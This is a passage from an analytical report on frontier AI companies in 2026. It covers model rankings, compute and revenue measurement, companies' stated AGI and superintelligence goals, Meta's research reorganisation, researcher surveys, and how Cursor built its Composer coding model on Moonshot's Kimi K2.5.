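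All seven are general-purpose models, and even Nemotron can produce a passable office document. The leaders differ from the others mainly in being able to keep working through a long, difficult job. Amazon's private test of very long programming tasks shows the same pattern, with Fable 5.2 scoring 72.6, Ergo 20.5 and Kimi 13.1. Amazon had a strong incentive to choose tests that suited Ergo, so it is fairly believable that Ergo is this far behind the leader.

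The order at the very top is less stable. Epoch AI combines many tests into its own capabilities index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but that Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 later set a record of 174.

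In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law. They deliberately left out government and property because they expect frontier models to matter most in fields where customers will pay for them. That choice is defensible, but a different selection of fields might well have put another model first.

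A model's score also depends on its effort setting. When Artificial Analysis ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the October index, it scored 35 at low effort, which would rank it well below Kimi, and 58 at maximum effort, which cost ten times as much per task.

### From models to companies

Even a perfect ranking of models would not be a ranking of companies, because one company can hold several places. In October, the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, as OpenAI did with the one that wrote the 722 mathematics manuscripts.

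Price further complicates the comparison. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of the leading model for $1.27 a task. Anthropic had the better model at the time, but OpenAI's was a better choice for a customer with a million routine tasks. A company can also make money from AI with a mediocre model. Nvidia profits whichever laboratory is ahead, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic.

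AI work is easiest to measure at companies that do little else. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic, where nearly every job has some connection with AI models. A similar archive for Amazon would contain mostly warehouse and delivery jobs.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) tried to trace AI through the American national accounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. They found that Google and Meta do not disclose the revenue or profit of their AI research units, and that the big cloud companies do not separate AI from ordinary cloud services. In January 2026 they could also say little about the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, because both were privately held. Much more about those two has come out since, so the missing information is now mainly about the conglomerates.

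Accounting rules explain only part of this. Suppose a better version of Gemini makes people use Google's search engine more, and advertisers pay more as a result. Google would record the money as advertising revenue, and even its accountants might struggle to say how much of it came from Gemini. Tencent and ByteDance have the same difficulty. Epoch AI lists indirect earnings through advertising and cloud services as one of five ways Chinese AI companies make money.

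Computing power is just as hard to assign to a particular model. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with about as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100 chips. Outsiders cannot tell from this how many were used to train Gemini, to run it, to support Google's other services or to supply customers. Those customers include Anthropic, which uses some of Google's chips to train models that compete with Gemini.

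Estimates of training compute avoid this problem because each one covers a single model. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 94 times the threshold at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. But Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. No Anthropic model is in the top seven, but given how much the company spends on compute, missing data is a more likely explanation than small training runs.

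### Companies that name AGI or superintelligence

Five of the sixteen companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) mention AGI or superintelligence in the statements quoted in the first table, but they do not all mean the same thing by these terms.

OpenAI adopted the goal of building AGI before it had a product. According to its charter, if AGI was coming anyway, its founders wanted a say in how it arrived and who benefited. The term has since gained legal significance. Fletcher and Khan note that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft requires independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. They also describe Elon Musk's claim, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, GPT-4 would have fallen outside Microsoft's licence under the terms at the time.

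Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, when he described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the final goal. Wu may well believe this, but it also suits Alibaba's cloud computing business, because more ambitious AI goals mean customers will need to rent more computing power.

Microsoft's stated goal is the most unusual of the five. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, proposed "humanist superintelligence", meaning AI that would serve people and stay within limits. He was wary of an unbounded system that could act on its own, so he described systems that "tend towards the domain specific", such as one that could outperform doctors at diagnosis. This is closer to a set of very powerful specialised systems than to a single general one, although Microsoft is training general-purpose models to get there. A survey of stated goals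 would still list Microsoft among the most ambitious companies, because superintelligence is a higher level than AGI.

Google DeepMind and xAI leave AGI out of their formal missions, but their leaders use the term freely. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published its plans for managing AGI's dangers under the title *Taking a responsible path to AGI*. Musk said at xAI's launch that he wanted to build a good AGI to understand the universe.

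### Companies that avoid the words

Anthropic has a great deal to say about very advanced AI, but Dario Amodei, who prefers "powerful AI", complained in a 2024 essay that the term AGI had gathered "sci-fi baggage". Fletcher and Khan describe two other views from the company's founders. Daniela Amodei, its president, has suggested that in some respects AGI may already be here, because Claude can program about as well as Anthropic's best engineers. Ben Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes a way to recognise it:

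1. An employer takes on an agent to do a job, without knowing whether it is a person or an AI.
2. If the employer decides to hire the agent and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job.
3. AI is transformative once it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by how much money they pay.

This is very close to OpenAI's standard of "economically valuable work", so Anthropic and OpenAI have much the same aim, though they word it differently. Many people would count AI that met this standard as AGI.

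Other companies avoid the words because they expect something different or want to sell something different. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said in 2024 that AGI was probably more than ten years away, and he has long urged the industry to work more on useful applications. Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks AGI has arrived, but his customers build it. Tencent's motto is too general to distinguish it from most other technology companies.

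ByteDance and Moonshot are harder to classify. ByteDance's AI team promises only "the industry's most advanced" models, but in 2025 it started a long-term AGI research programme. Moonshot's slogan about energy and intelligence is vague, but its founder, Yang Zhilin, has described AGI in interviews as the company's purpose.

### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models while rejecting AGI as an aim, and they have given different reasons.

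Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in April 2024 that the rhetoric of AGI was about "creating God" and that, as an atheist, he did not believe in it. He worried instead that a few American companies would control all the language models, which increasingly shape what people read and how they understand the world. A good French model that anyone can download would be a solution to that problem, and building one does not require agreement on what AGI means.

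Cohere's objection was technical. Nick Frosst, another of its founders, told the same newspaper in May 2025 that "the technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there." He argued that a language model predicts the next word, which is very different from what a person does. This was a respectable position at the time, and Peter Voss had argued something similar. It is harder to hold after a year in which language models proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. But a model that excels at mathematics can't necessarily do everything a person can, so Frosst could still be right about AGI even if he underestimated what word prediction would achieve.

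Both companies also have a commercial reason for modesty. Neither can spend $10 billion a quarter on computing, so they would expect to lose a race to AGI, but a customer who wants a private system for summarising insurance claims may not need the best model. This commercial interest doesn't make their stated reasons insincere, just as Alibaba's cloud business doesn't make Wu insincere.

Mistral and Cohere are building general-purpose AI, just as DeepSeek is. Mistral Large 4 can program, automate business tasks and draft office documents. Mensch's views on AGI don't change this, because a model's breadth does not depend on what its developer hopes it will become.

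### Who drops off the list

Whether a company mentions AGI or superintelligence is a poor test of whether it is building general-purpose AI. In the first table, eleven of the sixteen companies' own statements mention neither, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Counting what leaders and research teams have said elsewhere would add Google DeepMind, xAI, Moonshot and ByteDance. The test would still exclude Anthropic, Amazon, Nvidia, Tencent, Baidu, Mistral and Cohere, one of which has the highest-ranked model.

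Whether a company has trained a general-purpose model is the better test for this group because every company in it passes, though it puts Nemotron and Claude Fable 5.2 in the same category.

Requiring a frontier model would make the list much shorter. A cut-off of 50 points on the October index would leave only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and lowering it to 45 would add Moonshot. DeepSeek and Z.ai both name AGI as their purpose, but their best models scored 32, four points below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

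The results also depend on the month. In January 2026, Carpinelli and colleagues listed some of the main AI laboratories, including Baidu, Tencent and Mistral but not Moonshot or Amazon. By December, Moonshot had the best open-weight model in the world and Amazon had the best American one.

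## Leaders' goals and researchers' priorities: Meta

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would build general intelligence. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, disliked the phrase and thought that language models, which Meta was then releasing, would never reach human-level intelligence. Both men spoke publicly about Meta's AI for almost two years, so anyone classifying the company by its stated goal had to decide which of them to believe.

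### FAIR before 2024

LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, set up Facebook AI Research, or FAIR, in December 2013. He has often said that he took the job on condition that the laboratory could publish its work. Its researchers were largely free to choose what they studied, and they gave away papers, code and trained models. PyTorch, their software for building neural networks, became so popular that OpenAI adopted it as its standard in 2020.

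Much of FAIR's work was specialised. Fortune (2024) credited the laboratory with breakthroughs in machine translation and computer vision. In 2022 its researchers presented Cicero, which played the negotiating game Diplomacy, and ESMFold, which they used to predict the shapes of more than 600 million proteins. Fortune wrote that AGI was "historically never the company's main concern". Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Meta until mid-2022, had dismissed the idea as "technobabble", according to DailyAI's *Zuckerberg says Meta is joining the race to build AGI* (2024).

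The success of ChatGPT changed Meta's priorities before it changed the company's stated goal. In early 2023 Zuckerberg created a product group called GenAI, and that spring Meta laid off the protein team. In February a group at FAIR had published Llama, a language model with up to 65 billion parameters. The largest version was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than five times the threshold the EU later chose for general-purpose models. Meta had therefore trained a general-purpose model nearly eleven months before Zuckerberg made general intelligence the goal. GenAI took over the work and released Llama 2 in July 2023.

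### Zuckerberg's announcement

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's "long-term vision is to build general intelligence" and promised to release it openly and responsibly, VentureBeat reported. He wanted it largely for products, including assistants for users, AI versions of creators for their fans, and AI agents for businesses, and had concluded that "this next generation of services requires building full general intelligence" (Constellation Research, *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source*). He told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition of general intelligence and that breadth mattered most to him.

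He was also recruiting researchers. MediaPost's *Meta Doubles Down On AI, Fuses Efforts* quotes him as saying that the goal was worth stating publicly because top researchers are often drawn to "the more ambitious problems". Meta was buying Nvidia's H100 chips on a scale that only Microsoft matched. He moved FAIR and GenAI closer together.

GenAI and FAIR continued to do different work. GenAI trained Llama 3, whose largest version, released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That version matched or beat closed rivals on several benchmarks (Fortune, November 2024). FAIR had about 500 staff, and LeCun was steering its long-term research towards a design he thought would eventually replace language models.

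### Why LeCun objected

LeCun objected to the term AGI on the grounds that human intelligence isn't general. He argued that people are good at what evolution and experience have prepared them for and very bad at much else, so he preferred "human-level AI" or "advanced machine intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that a brain can learn a huge range of things without being the best possible machine for all of them.

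The disagreement about method mattered more. One of LeCun's arguments was that a model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. If each token has an independent probability *e* of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. When *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of staying correct, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1 per cent chance.

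This argument has become much less convincing. It assumes that models go wrong "irrecoverably", but models trained to reason can notice a mistake and go back, and by 2026 they were writing proofs far longer than 5,000 tokens.

His argument about data has held up better. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at roughly two million bytes a second, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and it includes much about how objects move and fall that people don't write down. Language models' success in mathematics does not refute this argument, because mathematics is already written in symbols.

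LeCun's alternative was a "world model", which predicts what will happen next in its surroundings. In FAIR's version, the program receives part of a video, converts it into an abstract description, and predicts the description of the missing part without reproducing every pixel. To plan, it predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the one that should bring it closest to its goal. In June 2025, FAIR released V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories where it had not been trained.

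FAIR's world-model team was aiming at human-level intelligence, but its models could not write a sentence. Meanwhile, Meta's product group was training a general-purpose model. Anyone who judged the FAIR team only by its models would see a specialised laboratory and miss why its members were doing the work.

### The overhaul of 2025

GenAI's Llama 4 disappointed users when it came out in April 2025, and critics accused Meta of manipulating the model's test results. A Meta executive denied that the company had trained on the test questions, saying "we would never do that" (Fortune, 2026). LeCun later told the *Financial Times* that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

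Zuckerberg now set the research agenda much more directly. In June, Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Wang took charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs, which absorbed FAIR and the product teams and added a small group, TBD Lab, to train the next models. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of staffing and equipping the unit in the billions. Zuckerberg wrote in July that superintelligence was "now in sight".

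LeCun kept his title at FAIR and said that its mission had not changed, but the laboratory's position did change. Wang told staff in August that TBD Lab would take FAIR's ideas into its large training runs, and *The Information* reported in October that FAIR's papers now faced an extra review before publication. Later that month Meta cut about 600 jobs from the superintelligence unit, including many at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Wang justified the cuts to staff by saying that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and would give each person more responsibility.

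In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to found a company that would develop world models, with Meta as a partner. In the *Financial Times* interview, published in January 2026, he said that Wang had not tried to direct his research. But he suspected that people at Meta wanted him to stop calling language models a dead end for reaching superintelligence.

### What Meta works on in late 2026

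Meta released the new unit's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The model was closed, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes as a pivot from Meta's open-source strategy. Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

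The unit's declared aim is "personal superintelligence", which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) explains as an assistant that would help people everywhere with "the things that matter most to them". The term sounds more ambitious than general intelligence, but a good assistant might fit Meta's description without coming close to the usual definitions of superintelligence. Meta is putting Muse Spark into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads.

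Meta's products since then have centred on agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. In Fortune's July report, Zuckerberg described the focus as "strong agentic and multimodal models at very low cost" (multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text). Meta then launched a personal agent, also called Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg expects the agent to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's apps do.

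Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the company's most capable models and reports tests in law, finance, health and programming. It also includes a small experiment on generality. The researchers ran the older Muse Spark 1.3 and the larger Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, then plotted each model's scores on the kinds of task they had trained it for against its scores on tasks they had not targeted. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than the older model's trend would predict. Meta attributes this to the larger pretrained model on which Muse Wonder Full is built. The result is one that a developer of general-purpose AI would want, but it is suggestive at best, because the experiment covered only two models and Meta chose both sets of tasks. Meta also plans to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for the Muse agent.

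In November, Meta introduced Muse Ember, a small model for the routine parts of an agent's work, such as extracting facts from long documents. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

Meta is building general-purpose AI. Its chief executive's goal and its main research programme are closer than in 2024, partly because the leading dissenter has left and partly because "superintelligence" now refers to a product Meta already sells.

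### DeepSeek and OpenAI

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, set the company's goal and, by his own account, let staff decide much of how to pursue it. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the goal was AGI and that research was organised entirely from the bottom up. He said staff found their own collaborators and could use the company's chips without asking permission. If an idea looked promising, management gave it more people and computing power.

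His example was multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a language model needs to generate text. According to Liang, it began with one young researcher's personal interest, and a team then spent months making it work. DeepSeek used it in its V2 model and published the method, so outsiders can confirm that the technique exists and matters, but they have only Liang's account of how it began. His staff also faced some outside pressure. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the attempt failed and delayed the model.

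Several former OpenAI researchers have complained that products get in the way of other work. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

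Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, left in January 2026 to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". The *Financial Times* reported the next month that OpenAI was putting ChatGPT ahead of long-term work. Its sources said researchers had to apply for computing power, and those working on something other than language models often received too little or none. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and included hundreds of projects started by researchers themselves.

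People who resign have usually lost an argument, so their accounts probably overstate how bad things were, while a research chief has good reason to reassure the staff who remain. The two sides may also disagree less than it appears. Chen could see a project to make language models reason for longer as foundational research, while someone who wanted to replace language models could see it as product work.

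### Job advertisements, computing power and papers

Outsiders can look for firmer evidence in what companies advertise, buy and publish. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the vacancies at several leading laboratories in early March 2026.

| Share of advertised jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
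| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Of which, technical help for customers adopting AI | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Vacancies show where a company is growing. A company with an established research team may need to hire mostly salespeople, so these figures don't establish that both laboratories care much more about selling AI than about inventing it. One advertisement can also lead to ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson point out. The figures also don't measure spending, since a single researcher may use more computing power than an entire sales office.

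Job advertisements are better evidence of new projects. OpenAI had 15 openings for work on a consumer device, 21 in chip design and seven in robotics, and Google DeepMind had nine in robotics. Anthropic was hiring people to build simulated settings where its models could practise long tasks. That suggests an effort to make general models better at office work, although nobody had announced that goal.

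Analysing job advertisements works best for independent laboratories. Google DeepMind's advertisements show little about efforts to sell Gemini, because Google's existing sales staff sell it, and Meta would pose the same difficulty. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, limits its daily archive to Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has also studied 1,604 advertisements from Chinese AI companies. It found that DeepSeek was seeking someone to run a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Z.ai was recruiting more for sales to businesses than Moonshot was.

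How companies divide their computing power would be better evidence than job advertisements if they published it. The clearest picture is an outside estimate from October 2025, in which Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing at about $7 billion. Roughly $5 billion of that went on research and training, and $2 billion on running models for customers. The final training runs of the models OpenAI released probably cost less than $1 billion, so most of the $5 billion went on experiments, training data and models it never released.

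This fits Chen's statement that research takes most of the computing power, but it does not settle his dispute with the former staff, because "research" covers both experiments to improve next month's ChatGPT and experiments to find a successor to language models. Even this much information is missing for Meta. It spent about $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, but that total does not show how much computing power goes to research, since the same kinds of chip that train Muse also run the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see.

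Promises about computing power need checking too. In 2023 OpenAI said that Leike's team would receive 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, but people familiar with the team told journalists the following year that it never received that share.

Published papers are the easiest evidence of a company's priorities to collect, but they are increasingly misleading. OpenAI left the model's size, data and training compute out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some strategically important papers. Companies tend to publish most freely on work that rivals cannot easily turn into a product. Someone reading Meta's papers in 2024 would have learned a lot about world models but might have underestimated how important Llama was to the company.

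New kinds of job vacancy and recent models, taken together, seem to be the best available substitute for the compute figures when judging what a laboratory will build next. In 2026, both suggested that the companies would build agents, whatever they were saying about superintelligence.

### What AI researchers think of AGI as a goal

Surveys of researchers might offer a more direct way to compare leaders' goals with their staff's. The best-known is by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes its finding that 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Asked about priorities, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and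 23 per cent preferred pursuing AGI directly.

These results are weak evidence of what staff at AI companies think. Of the 475 respondents, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent, or about 90 people, worked in corporate research (AAAI (2025)). About a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body. If the share who chose AGI was in that range, between 150 and 260 people answered the AGI questions, perhaps 30 to 50 of them from companies.

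The minorities were 24 and 23 per cent and corporate researchers were only 19 per cent, so every corporate researcher could have disagreed with the majority on both questions. That is very unlikely, but the published percentages don't rule it out. "Corporate research" also covers many companies that have never tried to train a leading model.

Another weakness of the question about priorities is that its two options do not exclude each other. A researcher at Anthropic might well want both extremely capable AI and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. The question about scaling is clearer, but people answered it before most of the advances in reasoning models, and they may disagree about whether those advances count as scaling up.

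In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey, of 4,260 researchers, which also leans towards universities. Of the respondents, 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. Only 3 per cent named a threat to humanity's existence as their greatest worry about AI, while 5 per cent named hype. The survey is good evidence that academic researchers do not share the preoccupations of the best-known company leaders. It is still unknown whether the companies' own researchers share them.

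### The case against AGI as the guiding goal

Some researchers argue that the field should drop the goal altogether. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six ways in which talk of AGI makes it harder to choose good goals:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
- A vague target makes for poor experiments, because almost any result can count as progress.
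- Definitions of intelligence contain judgements about what is valuable, which researchers then present as purely technical.
- Incentives or luck can make a goal popular without its having much merit. One example is chasing the top score on a well-known benchmark.
- The promise of a general tool lets developers put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- The cost of large models, and the assumption that AI will replace experts, leave most communities and disciplines out of the decisions.

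They recommend more specific and more varied goals, chosen by a wider range of people. In practice, this would spread computing power more evenly across different kinds of research.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough, and they credit the "Levels of AGI" grid with avoiding some of these problems. But people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one large vision to unite the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The term also carries so much cultural baggage that careful definitions may not help. If the field must have a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings".

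Their diagnosis of the confusion is convincing, and Meta's redefinition of superintelligence as a helpful assistant is a good example of it. Their suggested replacement is weaker, because benefiting people is at least as vague a goal as AGI, and every company in this field already claims to have it. Their argument about engineering also looks different after 2026, because concentrating on very general models has produced major results in mathematics and programming, though nobody can say what the same money would have achieved if researchers had spread it more widely.

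Another reply is that a vague goal can still attract money and people. Zuckerberg made this point about recruitment in January 2024. Belsunces Gonçalves, a critic of the whole enterprise, describes a similar effect on fundraising in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). A narrowly defined technology such as artificial insulin either works or fails, and failure is hard to recover from. AGI has no agreed definition or date, so its promoters can revise the promise after a disappointment, and investors with quite different hopes can all fund it.

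This explains why the goal persists, but it does not show that the goal is a good one, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would call it an example of incentives determining the goal. It does give outsiders a reason to take even vague statements about AGI seriously, since real money and researchers are behind them. At Meta, "general intelligence" was broad enough to cover both Llama and LeCun's world models. Zuckerberg chose between them eighteen months later, when he decided whom to hire and which teams to cut.

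## Companies that serve one trade: Cursor and others

Meta had enough computing power to train language models and world models at the same time. A company that serves a single trade usually has far less and has to decide how much of its AI to make itself. Cursor, a tool for writing software, began by paying to use other companies' models and within about three years was helping to train a general-purpose one.

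### Renting, adapting or training a model

The quickest way for such a company to start is to pay for access to another firm's general-purpose model. It then works on the program that customers see, the instructions it gives the model and the tools the model can use.

A company can also train an open-weight model further on material from its trade, which costs more upfront but gives it control over how the model runs. Training a model from scratch costs the most.

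Many businesses that are not AI laboratories now adapt models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid the models' developers, so spending figures are a poor guide to how common this practice is.

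### Cursor's first models

Anysphere, which makes Cursor, originally said it wanted to build a better code editor, the program in which programmers write and change code. This was a modest goal by the industry's standards. In *We Raised $8M from OpenAI*, the founders looked forward to a tool that might write most of the world's software, but they did not mention AGI. OpenAI supplied $8 million of the company's first $11 million in funding.

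By May 2024 Cursor was using two models together to edit programs. Its *Editing Files at 1000 Tokens per Second* describes how a rented model, a leading general one such as GPT-4o, discussed the problem with the user and planned the change. A smaller, adapted model then rewrote the file.

Cursor had used GPT-4 for the rewriting too. To replace it, the engineers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, a Chinese open-weight model, on example edits, many of them produced with the help of GPT-4. They preferred the Llama version, which had 70 billion parameters. On about 450 test edits graded by Claude 3 Opus, it scored higher than GPT-4o and nearly as high as Claude 3 Opus itself.

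The main gain was speed. Most of a file stays the same during an edit, so Cursor's software guessed that the next stretch of text would match the original, and the model checked many tokens at once instead of generating them one by one. This made rewriting about nine times as fast as Cursor's earlier system with GPT-4. Cursor could not use the technique with Anthropic's models because it did not control how they ran. For this reason, a company might adapt a model it can run itself even when a better one is available to rent.

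Renting other companies' models remained a large part of Cursor's business. According to Semafor, Cursor charged programmers a monthly subscription, paid OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models, and became one of Anthropic's biggest customers. Meanwhile, Anthropic was selling its own programming tool, Claude Code, to the same people.

### Composer and its Chinese base

In late 2025, Cursor released Composer, its first model for doing programming tasks as an agent. Cursor used reinforcement learning to specialise it for software engineering, and wanted it to be fast enough that users would not lose their train of thought. Composer 1.5 used more than 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Composer 2, released in March 2026, added another long round of pretraining.

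Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, the open-weight general model from Moonshot AI, but left this out of the launch announcement. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that a developer spotted a reference to Kimi in data that Cursor's service returned, and that a co-founder, Aman Sanger, acknowledged the omission. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the use was part of "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI.

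Cursor then published its method in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team chose Kimi after testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they ran. The training had three main steps:

1. The team continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of data, most of it code.
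2. It fine-tuned the model briefly on selected programming tasks.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted each problem several times in a simulated Cursor workspace, with the same tools that customers' models have. The team rewarded correct, concise code that followed good engineering practice.

The model also earned rewards for being pleasant to work with. It lost marks, for example, for leaving items on a to-do list unfinished or taking a long time over easy requests.

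To test whether the extra pretraining helped, the team gave three copies of a small Qwen model different amounts of it, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code also received higher rewards after the reinforcement learning. The experiment is small, but it supports the idea that a model benefits from both knowledge of a trade and practice at it.

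The table gives scores from March 2026. Where a developer had published its own score for its model, that figure is in brackets.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

How much Cursor improved Kimi depends on the benchmark. Composer 2 gained 25 points on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, it scored less than a point above the score Moonshot had reported for the original model.

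The Cursor Research Team argues that the public tests are unrealistic. The typical CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in the public tests the team examined, and its description is much vaguer. The criticism is fair, and Terminal-Bench also shows a clear gain. But Kimi K2.5 scored eight points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's software than in Moonshot's, so the tools around a model evidently have a large effect on its score. Some of the gain from Cursor's training probably came from fitting the model to Cursor's own software.

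The main attraction for customers was the price. Composer 2.5, the next version, used the same base model and cost $0.50 per million input tokens. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of programming agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 13 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

### How much of Composer was Cursor's work

Cursor started with another company's model but did most of the training itself. Particle.news reports a Cursor vice president's estimate that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the Kimi base. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share at 85 per cent, or nearly six times the compute that went into the base. The EU would normally treat an adapter as a provider at a much lower mark, one-third of the base's compute.

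Pretraining the original Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that was at most 15 per cent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, the total was at least 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This estimate relies on Cursor's percentages, and reinforcement learning is awkward to compare with pretraining because much of its compute is used to generate attempts. Cursor used its compute to make a general model better at one trade, which did not make Composer a broader model than Kimi.

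It is harder to say whether Composer was still general-purpose. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, could discuss history or draft a letter, and more training on code is unlikely to have erased those abilities. But the team tested only programming and described its aim as "specializing entirely on coding ability". Composer is best described as a specialised model made from a general one, though we don't know how much of the original breadth it kept.

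Composer also drew political attention. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It compares the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which took years and billions of dollars to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Anysphere, Airbnb and DoorDash as its main examples. The committees found that no American open-weight model offered the performance that customers wanted at the price they wanted. (Amazon announced Ergo eleven days later.)

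DoorDash told the committees that replacing one of its Chinese models might take six months. Composer would presumably be harder to replace, because Cursor made it by training Kimi's weights further. Cursor could reuse its data and methods on another base model, but it would have to pay for the training again.

### Grok 4.5, SpaceX and the new name

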